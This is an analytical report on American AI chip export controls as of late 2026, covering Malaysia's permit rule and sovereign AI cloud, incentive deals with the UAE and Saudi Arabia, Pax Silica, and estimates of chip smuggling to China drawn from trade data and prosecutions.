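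The advantage may not last. On 25 November 2026, the administration proposed duties on 14 economies, including Malaysia, over excess factory capacity. A senior American official said the duties could begin in January at the earliest (Free Malaysia Today's *AS umum cadangan tarif baharu terhadap rakan dagang utama termasuk Malaysia* (2026)). Johari said Washington had indicated a range of 18 to 25 percent for Malaysia, and that he would negotiate until the first quarter of 2027 to keep the overall tariff at or below 19 percent (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia to seek 19% US tariff ceiling in talks until March 2027* (2026)). If the new duty were added to the existing 10 percent, his ceiling would limit it to 9 percentage points.

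Johari was relying on the tariff rate in an agreement he had called void eight months earlier. His legal position would be weak even if Malaysia had ratified the agreement, because the 19 percent rate applied only to the reciprocal tariff and Article 7.4 expressly permits further duties over unfair trade. Wong Chen, who chaired the parliamentary committee on international trade, had objected to that article within days of the signing, saying that "when we sign an agreement, we expect finality".

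The November proposal also covers Japan and South Korea, according to The News International's *Which Asian nations have reached trade agreements with Trump?* (2026). Both countries and the EU had made trade deals with Trump in 2025, but those deals have not protected them from new tariff proposals. Washington could still use the proposed duties to revive the alignment clauses by offering Malaysia its 19 percent tariff ceiling in return for ratification.

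### Malaysia's permit rule for American AI chips

Malaysia took its clearest step towards American export controls more than three months before it signed its trade agreement with the United States. On 14 July 2025, Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting high-performance AI chips of American origin would need a permit, with immediate effect. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) also applies the rule to chips that only pass through Malaysia.

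The legal basis is Section 12 of Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010, a "catch-all" provision for goods that are not on the country's list of strategic items. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days before a shipment if they know or reasonably suspect that someone will misuse the goods. MITI explained in The Star's *Miti imposes permit requirement on US-origin AI chip exports* (2025) that it used the provision to close a gap while it considered adding the chips to the list. Malaysia could therefore act without waiting for parliament.

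The rule came before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have caused it, but American pressure may have. Trump had announced his tariff on Malaysia in April 2025, and MITI was already briefing politicians on the trade talks in May. Washington was also worried about chip smuggling through Malaysia. The Malaysian government had its own reasons to act, since it could lose access to American chips if it gained a reputation for diversion. The timing is consistent with all of these motives. The October promise to align with American controls would partly have confirmed a policy Malaysia had already begun, so the signed text is a poor measure of what the tariff bargaining achieved.

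The permit rule is also much narrower than alignment with all American controls. Consider a Malaysian company that owns 1,000 Nvidia chips:

- If it wants to ship them to Shanghai, it needs a Malaysian permit.
- If it keeps them in Johor and rents their computing power to a company in Shanghai, no chip leaves the country and the permit rule does not apply.

The American rule of November 2026 was meant to deal with the second case. Malaysia's rule also covers only American-origin chips, and its effect depends on how many permits officials refuse.

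Badrul Hisham pointed out that, to enforce the control, Malaysian officials also need specialists who can classify chips by measures such as total processing performance, and recommended clearer rules on technology that companies transfer through the cloud. Global Trade Alert (2025), a database of trade measures, lists the permit requirement as in force, but its entry dates from the day MITI announced the rule, so it is evidence only that Malaysia adopted the control. Establishing how well the control works would require records of permits, inspections and prosecutions.

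### Malaysia's American and Chinese AI systems

While the trade agreement remained unratified, Malaysia was choosing suppliers for a state AI project. Anwar's government had set aside RM2 billion (about $480 million) in its 2026 budget for a "sovereign" AI cloud that would keep classified and personal data under Malaysian control. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's chips (Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning*, 2026). Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026) reports that the model under evaluation was the Ascend 910C and that the government had not announced a decision.

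Choosing Huawei would have made Malaysia the first foreign government known to have officially picked Chinese AI chips over American ones. *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Bloomberg story, added that Trump officials had warned countries the year before against buying these chips. A person familiar with the discussions said the Malaysian government saw the choice as purely commercial.

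In late October, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Anwar to ask for a role for American companies. Rubio argued that Malaysia had let Huawei into a 5G mobile network project alongside Sweden's Ericsson, so it should let American firms into this one, according to 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a later Bloomberg report. He proposed an IBM-led group that included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business. Malaysian officials were unhappy with the request but decided to accommodate it after the United States offered $50 million.

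Malaysia's communications regulator announced the offer on 18 November. It stressed that Malaysia would decide on the design and procurement, and that the data would stay in the country under Malaysian law (The Business Times' *US, Malaysia to strengthen sovereign AI cloud development* (2026)). On 9 December Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one using American technology and one using Chinese technology (Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026)).

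American pressure had modest success here. Washington got its companies into a project that had seemed likely to go to Huawei, at a cost of roughly a tenth of the original budget, but it did not get Malaysia to exclude Chinese technology. The reports don't mention a tariff threat, so the case is better evidence of what a diplomatic request backed by money can achieve than of what market access can.

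Buying Huawei chips also differs from backfilling or diversion because it sends no American hardware to China. It could still conflict with Article 5.2(2), which covers Malaysians' dealings with companies on the Entity List. If the agreement were in force, the United States could object to the Chinese half of the project on that ground, and Malaysia could reply that it had promised to cooperate only within its own laws.

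Malaysia had planned a single system to hold all its government data. Its officials now have to work out how the American and Chinese systems will operate together, and which one will hold the classified information.

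## Offers of chips, investment and membership

The $50 million the United States offered for Malaysia's AI cloud is small compared with its offers to other countries since January 2025, which include chip quotas, licence-free imports and membership of a supply-chain group. An incentive supports alignment if the partner has to tighten its export controls to get it and would lose it by relaxing them. If neither is true, the United States is mainly selling technology.

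### The AI Diffusion Framework

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in its last days in office. As CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains, it sorted countries into three tiers:

- Tier 1 was a group of 18 close allies, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which could buy AI chips without a limit.
- Tier 2 was most of the world, from India and Switzerland to Yemen. Each country could import computing power equal to 49,901 of Nvidia's H100 chips through 2027.
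- Tier 3 was countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia. BIS would presume that it should refuse their licences.

The Tier 2 quota was for the whole period, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028. Small orders of up to 1,699 H100s did not count towards it. The quota was equivalent to 50,000 H100s, which cost about $1.25 billion, but CSIS calculated that it would allow only about 13,000 of the newer GB300 chips.

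A company based in a Tier 2 country could apply for a larger allowance. The US government strongly encouraged it to obtain an assurance from its own government first. The company had to meet strict security standards and show that it was cutting its dependence on Chinese suppliers, and four US departments had to approve the application. An approved company could acquire up to about 100,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by the end of 2027.

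The framework also barred American companies from placing more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one Tier 2 country. A cloud company with a million H100s could have put up to 70,000 in Malaysia. CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably exceed the limit.

CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to bitterly resent being in the middle tier despite their strong support for American security policy. Malaysia had the most to lose because its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with much of the demand coming from ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent. The UAE stood to gain because its buyers had previously needed a licence for any controlled chip.

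CSIS worried mainly that middle-tier countries would slowly build an alternative to American technology, perhaps with Chinese open-source models. Nobody can test that prediction, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework. Morrison Foerster notes that industry, allies and partners had all protested against it.

### Chips for the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

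Trump replaced the quotas with separate deals. In May 2025 he and the UAE's president announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A fifth of the chips would go to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there.

In return, according to the White House, the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large as its own. It also promised to align its national security regulations with American ones, a pledge that BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* mentions too.

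The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that American worries about smuggling to China had put the deal on hold. In October, Bloomberg reported that Washington had issued the first licences after the UAE made concrete plans for matching investments in the United States. The delay suggests that Washington was willing to withhold chips, but the reported breakthrough concerned investment rather than smuggling.

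In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. That is equivalent to about 133,000 H100s per company by CSIS's conversion, more than two and a half times what the framework had allowed a Tier 2 country. Saudi Arabia had just raised its promised investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

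From 10 July 2026, the UAE's government and approved companies no longer needed a licence to import advanced chips, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). These companies include G42, its subsidiary Core42, and American companies such as Amazon and xAI. Ata (2026) reported in *Major US boost for UAE* that the UAE became the first Arab country in A:5, a group of trusted export destinations.

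The Commerce Department justified the change by citing Emirati help against Iran, including during the war that began in February, as well as trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US to ‘significantly upgrade’ UAE’s export status in recognition of defence partnership* (Combs, 2026) also presented the new status as a reward for military cooperation. *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, said the UAE had sought this access for years and received it after helping in the war. If so, the UAE got its chips mostly through an alliance against Iran, and other countries could not get the same terms simply by tightening their export controls.

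Under the rule, Washington also promises to "favorably review" chip applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm. CNBC reported in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that MGX had paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its security risks. The payment does not prove that MGX bought favourable treatment, but it gives other governments another reason to doubt that Washington's rewards depend on export controls.

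Saudi Arabia did not receive the same status. Its companies still need a licence for each purchase, because the chip rule of November 2026 kept that requirement for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia.

### The American AI Exports Program

Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It invites companies to combine chips, data centres, models and software into packages for foreign buyers. Selected companies get faster export licensing, priority for federal credit and diplomatic support abroad, according to 凤凰网's summary of an Axios report. The Commerce Department runs the programme through its National SI Center, where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the administration's new term for AI (International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026)).

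By July 2026 the programme had received 78 applications. Officials had expected a third as many and warned that they were short of staff (IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026)). In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages and said that from 30 November companies could apply for help with specific foreign deals, according to Cailian Press's *美国启动AI出口计划* (2026). These figures measure how many companies want to sell, but they don't show that any foreign government has agreed to stricter controls.

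In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned that the programme could approve deals that companies would have made anyway. Subsidising such deals would bring the United States no extra influence. They wanted the administration to treat the programme as a foreign policy tool, which would presumably mean using its limited money and staff in countries where American support could change the outcome. Malaysia's AI cloud was one such case, because the government had been leaning towards Huawei.

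### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August 2026. A separate statement on AI opportunity had 35 signatories, including about 10 governments that had signed only that statement.

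The *Pax Silica Declaration* does not mention export controls. Its closest passage says that members should cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government with its own policy. The members also say they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration sets no deadline, creates no inspector and has no penalty for a member that does nothing.

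This vagueness made Pax Silica easy to join. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands as a member, yet five months later the Dutch government was fighting the MATCH Act. The EU signed on 25 June, and the European Commission said in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that this kind of cooperation would contribute to Europe's "tech sovereignty". Washington and Brussels could therefore sign the same document while disagreeing about who should decide what ASML sells.

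On 15 November 2026, ten members signed a more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration. It calls for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect sensitive technology and proposes five working groups, including one on security, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The signatories include Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the UAE, but not the Netherlands or Taiwan, whose companies matter most to China's supply of advanced machines and chips.

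The group's projects are mostly at an early stage. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had appropriated or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). The department also invited bids of up to $50 million for a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. The system would compare customs declarations with shipping records and speed up low-risk cargo. As of 17 November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

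The Panama system is the part of Pax Silica most likely to help enforce export controls. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean pointed out that real-time tracking could help officials follow AI chips, and that a second phase would include countries such as India and Indonesia. But cargo records would not show whether a Chinese company was renting chips that had reached their declared destination. Bean argued that Pax Silica was the best available forum, but acknowledged that it had produced few tangible results.

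### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS announced its new chip rule on 15 November, the same day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. The rule introduced a new licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore, a Pax Silica member. BowerGroupAsia had expected members to get some relief from export controls.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also warns governments that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower export status. It may also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

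The mention of import restrictions brings chip policy closer to a secondary tariff than any earlier American rule did. The United States could restrict imports from a country because it had let Chinese companies use restricted chips. But the warning does not specify a country, rate or legal basis, and the Supreme Court has ruled out tariffs under IEEPA. It also does not define "tolerate", so a host government cannot know how many inspections or prosecutions would be enough.

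### What partners give and get

| Offer | What the partner gives | What it gets | Who checks | If it breaks the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Framework (never enforced) | Tighter security and fewer Chinese suppliers | A larger chip allowance for approved companies | Four American departments | BIS could withdraw the company's approval |
| UAE deal and new status | Help against Iran, investment and a promise to align security rules | Chips without a licence for approved buyers | Commerce Department, which decides who is approved | Commerce could remove a buyer or lower the UAE's status |
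| Saudi approval of November 2025 | Investment, security measures and reports | Up to 35,000 GB300s for Humain | Commerce Department | Commerce could refuse the next licence |
| AI Exports Program | Payment for an American package | Technology, possibly with American financing | Commerce Department, which selects the sellers | Ordinary export law applies |
| Pax Silica | General support for secure supply chains | A promise to "endeavor" to provide access | No inspector | No stated penalty |

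The Diffusion Framework tied access to behaviour most closely, although its conditions applied mainly to companies. The Saudi approval rewards security inside data centres, which can prevent diversion without any change in Saudi law. The Exports Program mainly sells American technology. The UAE's deal combines these approaches, but investment and military help seem to have counted for more than export controls. Malaysia's trade agreement offers an even weaker inducement, because Washington "may" take Malaysian cooperation into account but does not have to.

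### Evidence that partners changed their behaviour

The best evidence that access to chips can change a partner's behaviour predates these offers. In December 2023 G42's chief executive told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Four months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that both governments supported. G42 gave up a real commercial option, and the timing fits the view that American access was the reason. But this was one company's choice of suppliers and did not bind other Emirati firms.

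There is less evidence of legal change. The UAE promised in 2025 to align its security regulations, but Washington mainly cited war, trade and investment when it upgraded the country's export status in 2026. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the upgrade would strengthen AI security (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company benefits from the upgrade, so published audits of its data centres would be more convincing than his assurance. Neither government has released audits that would let outsiders check where the chips are and who uses them.

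### Dependence or lost leverage

Supporters of generous access argue that it makes partners depend on American technology. CSIS cites an estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, so a country that stopped receiving new chips would soon fall behind. Engineers who have built their software around Nvidia's products would also find it hard to switch. The more a partner has invested, the more it would lose if Washington cut off supplies, which makes a threat to do so more effective.

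American law also restricts how the chips are used after delivery. Under the November rule, a data centre that later starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence, even if it bought the chips legally for another purpose. This also applies in the UAE, where American companies were due to receive four-fifths of the chips under the 2025 Emirati plan. Washington can punish those companies more easily than a foreign state company.

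The opposing argument is that Washington gives up its best bargaining tool once it delivers the chips. If it promises a partner 100,000 chips and delivers them all at once, it can then threaten only to withhold future models. If it delivers them in four equal shipments, each after an inspection, it can still withhold 75,000 after the first. The UAE's earlier licences gave Washington regular chances to pause shipments. The 2026 rule removed those chances for approved buyers, although Washington can still reverse the approval.

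Wider access creates more places from which chips can be diverted, as CSIS warned. Licensing lets officials ask about a buyer's customers before the chips ship, but an official reviewing thousands of routine sales may miss the suspicious one. Exempting well-run data centres from licensing could therefore improve enforcement, if the companies running them are as secure as Washington believes.

Dependence on American technology also makes partners nervous. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told the AI developer Anthropic that it needed licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The order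 covered models rather than chips, but a government choosing between Nvidia and Huawei could reasonably worry that Washington would restrict chips in the same way. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the decision suggested officials no longer valued the strategy behind the Exports Program.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models, which they can run on their own machines, as a backup. A guarantee would reduce a partner's reason to build or buy an alternative, much as limited promises do in Clayton and colleagues' model. It would also weaken Washington's threat to cut off supplies, unless the guarantee ended when a partner let chips reach banned users. With that condition, the two governments would need to agree in advance on who inspects the data centres and what counts as a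 breach.

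## Diversion: what trade data and prosecutions show

A threat to cut off a partner that lets chips reach banned users works only if someone detects the diversion. Smugglers don't declare what they ship, so researchers estimate the trade from customs statistics, company accounts, Chinese purchasing records and court files. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. One H100 equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as more than one. The same records provide much less evidence about whether the flow fell after host countries tightened their rules.

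### How researchers measure diversion

A legal shipment should appear in two sets of customs records, as an export from one country and an import into another. If the importing country records far more than the exporting country, some goods may have left under a false description or with a false destination. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) makes this comparison for servers, the computers that hold AI chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The Chinese figure is probably more reliable, because selling these chips is legal inside China and buyers there have less reason to disguise them.

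Trade records can also disagree when everyone reports honestly. Countries may classify the same machine differently, and goods that only pass through a free trade zone may never enter the export statistics. World Trade Atlas, a site that maps trade data, warns that customs codes are too broad to separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, so some of the $3.2 billion gap may be servers that anyone can buy. Even figures attributed to the same agency vary. TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) put Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia in March 2025 at $2.4 billion, while Tom's Hardware gave $1.87 billion, and both cited Taiwan's International Trade Administration.

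More trade through a country does not prove diversion. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* reports that in 2025 China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion and those from Singapore rose to $5.7 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by over a third. American toolmakers have factories in both Southeast Asian countries and may have lawfully produced much of this equipment there.

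Company accounts can mislead even more, because they often report revenue by the customer's billing location. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 percent of its revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but said that less than 2 percent came from products shipped there. A reader who took the first figure as a measure of chips sent to Singapore could wrongly conclude that most of them had gone missing.

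Researchers can also look for the chips in China. C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, in contracts with universities and research institutes (C4ADS, 2026). It also identified 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These findings are good evidence that restricted chips reach China but weak evidence of how many, because C4ADS could count only chips named in a document. The Federal Reserve (2026) similarly warns that its figures on Chinese computing systems are lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

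Finally, investigators can compare what a company bought with what it has. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of about 50,000 is the second-largest item in Epoch AI's list of suspected diversion, although the missing chips could also be in warehouses or at sites nobody visited.

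### Estimates of smuggled chips

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimate. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing of separate cards. CNAS (2025) estimated from this that around 100,000 H100s were for sale in December 2024, but called the data patchy and probably unreliable, since two sellers may have advertised the same chips, for example. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gave a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for all of 2024.

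The first of Epoch AI's two methods for estimating chip smuggling to China starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing, which add up to almost 300,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch AI lowers that number to account for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. Suppose the equivalent of 130,000 H100s reached China in the known cases. If investigators detect 25 percent of smuggling, the true total is 130,000 ÷ 0.25, or 520,000. If they detect 10 percent, it is 1.3 million, and if they detect 80 percent, it is about 160,000.

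Most of the uncertainty comes from that detection rate. Epoch AI's middle value of 25 percent is based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. With these assumptions, the first method gives a median of 530,000.

The second method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Adding the chips that buyers import without a dealer gives a median of 700,000. Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulations to reach its combined estimate of 660,000.

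| Estimate | Period | Main evidence | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Press reports and Chinese resale listings | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 chips |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | CNAS's 2024 figure, projected forward | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | Alleged diversions and resale market | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

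The three estimates overlap, but they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about dealers in 2024 from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the other two estimates would partly repeat the mistake. Epoch AI's figure is higher because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each of which is worth several older ones.

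Malaysia's trade figures offer a rough check from a separate source. Epoch AI values the 141,000 H100 equivalents in the largest American prosecution at $2.5 billion, or about $17,700 each. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap in the trade figures would represent 180,000 H100 equivalents, a little over a quarter of the combined median. That is plausible for one route among several, as long as most of the unrecorded servers contained AI chips.

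Smuggling on this scale would matter much more to China than to the world market. Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggled computing power equals about 3 percent of the world's AI total but roughly a third of China's. At the top of Epoch's range, China would have obtained most of its AI computing power illegally.

### Prosecutions

The largest case began on 19 March 2026, when American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. According to *AI Chip Smuggling*, by the London research institute BISI, Liaw and two colleagues allegedly used false documents to divert $2.5 billion of Nvidia-equipped servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. Epoch AI reports that the March indictment specifically alleges that $510 million of the servers reached China, all in April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the intermediary's orders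 went to China, but gives no total.

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed a broader indictment. *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (US Department of Justice, 2026) names Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and a new defendant, Shuwei Shao. It accuses Shao of using his companies to conceal that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (The Korea Times, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial, and Chang and Shao are fugitives.

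*DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) notes that the charges appear to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to smuggling. The charges do not accuse Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in early December that diversion was hard to control because it probably happened several sales away from Nvidia. He also said that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a do-not-ship list.

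The new indictment could change Epoch AI's estimate in either direction. In April the group treated Megaspeed's missing chips and the Super Micro servers as separate, because the companies appeared to have different suppliers. Together they make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged diversion in its list. If prosecutors are now describing some of the same servers, Epoch AI counted them twice. If the overlap were complete, the total would fall from about 282,000 H100 equivalents to 171,000. But Epoch AI also allowed that none of Megaspeed's missing chips had gone to China, and the indictment makes that less likely.

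Several smaller cases are also under way. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. The Texas company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025. In October 2026 US federal agents arrested the owner of a California technology company, whom the Department of Justice accuses of sending controlled servers to China (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026).

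| Case | Value | Countries | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Megaspeed | $2.5 billion of servers | United States, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | One defendant awaiting trial and two fugitives, December 2026 |
| Singapore fraud case | About $390 million of servers | Singapore, Malaysia | Three men charged, February 2025 |
| California company owner | More than $300 million of servers | United States, China | Indicted and arrested, October 2026 |
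| Order for 750 servers | About $170 million | United States, China | Three people arrested, March 2026 |
| Hao Global | At least $160 million of chips, including attempts | United States, China | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |

Hao Global admitted to exports and attempted exports worth less than 5 percent of the value in the table. The rest of the value comes from allegations, which a court may reject or reduce. Even the guilty plea does not establish that all of the company's chips reached China, and Epoch AI counts only 1,776 as having done so. The values also depend on the price used, since a smuggled server can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges.

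Prosecutions are a poor guide to when smuggling happens. Most of the conduct in the Super Micro case dates from 2024 and 2025, but the charges came in 2026. A rise in indictments may reflect smuggling that has since stopped, or it may reflect more investigators.

### Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbours

Singapore provides the clearest example of business moving to a neighbouring country. A Chinese AI company had been renting chips in a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary registered in Singapore. After Singapore began scrutinising AI technology more closely, the data centre's operator asked the customer to register in Malaysia instead, according to Tom's Hardware. Only the registration changed, and the chips stayed in Malaysia. This is a single case and concerns rented computing power, so it cannot show how much smuggling left Singapore.

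Malaysia's imports rose steeply at about the same time, which made American officials suspicious. According to Taiwanese figures cited by TrendForce, Malaysia bought $6.45 billion of graphics processors, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024. Some of this trade may have moved from Singapore. Malaysia was also building data centres quickly, and some buyers may have hurried to import chips before the quotas in America's Diffusion Framework were due to begin in May.

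In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia introduced its permit rule in July.

Attempts to move chips through Malaysia continued under the new rule. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers worth RM52.9 million that had been declared as computer components (The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026)). On 15 October they seized 30 more, worth about RM50 million, in transit between two Asian countries. Officials linked both shipments to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

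The seizures show that Malaysia enforces its permit rule at least some of the time, but not whether the rule reduced smuggling. The two shipments were worth about $25 million together, less than 2 percent of the average annual gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade records in 2024 and 2025. Customs may be catching a tiny part of a large flow, or smuggling may have fallen so much by 2026 that $25 million is a large part of it.

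Juniewicz's headline figures combine two full years, so they cannot separate the months before July 2025 from those after it. A monthly series would help, but Malaysia's rule began in the same month that the United States lifted its April restriction on the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia made for China. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in the three months after the restriction was imposed. Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall once it was lifted, so a drop in Malaysian shipments that summer could reflect lawful competition from the H20 rather than Malaysia's rule. China later restricted H20 imports itself, which may have revived demand for smuggled chips.

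Any comparison with 2026 has the same problem, because in January Washington opened a legal route to China for the stronger H200. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described this change as replacing strict exclusion with managed access. A buyer who can get an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler's price for one, though this does not apply to Blackwell chips, which remain off limits.

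There is even less evidence on other host and transit countries. C4ADS's 50 shipments show that some chips passed through Vietnam and India, but they are too few to reveal a trend. No published data series covers diversion through the United Arab Emirates both before and after its 2025 deal with Washington or its improved export status in 2026. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries is too recent to show up in any statistics.

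A convincing test of Malaysia's permit rule would compare the monthly gap in trade records for Malaysia with the gaps for Thailand, Vietnam and Indonesia, for at least a year before and after July 2025. If Malaysia's gap narrowed while the others stayed level, the rule would look effective. If a neighbour's gap widened by a similar amount, the trade had probably moved to that country. Malaysia could also publish how many permits it grants and refuses.

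It would be better to check chips' locations directly than to infer them from trade records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, which needs no new technology but requires the host's permission. Servers in known places could also establish roughly where a chip is by timing its replies to their signals, but this fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to imitate the chip elsewhere. The Chip Security Act would require audits or location checks of this kind.

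### Russian imports after 2022

Research on Russia provides a larger test of pressure on third countries, because Western governments banned thousands of products and Russia's neighbours kept publishing trade statistics. *The Eurasian Roundabout* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2023) found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose sharply after the sanctions began. Exports of sanctioned goods rose more than exports of other goods, which suggests rerouting rather than a general boom.

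Rerouting on a wider scale replaced much of what Russia had lost. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Kyiv School of Economics, 2024) estimates that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of goods useful on the battlefield between January and October 2023, only about 10 percent less than before the invasion. Much of this came through China and Hong Kong.

In December 2023 the United States threatened to sanction foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Turkish exports to Russia were about a third lower in the first quarter of 2024 than a year earlier, and Chinese exports to Russia were about 16 percent lower in March. Both figures cover all goods, so the declines include harmless trade that cautious banks refused to finance. Chinese exports recovered as traders found smaller banks and other ways to pay, and the total for 2024 was about 4 percent higher than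 for 2023.

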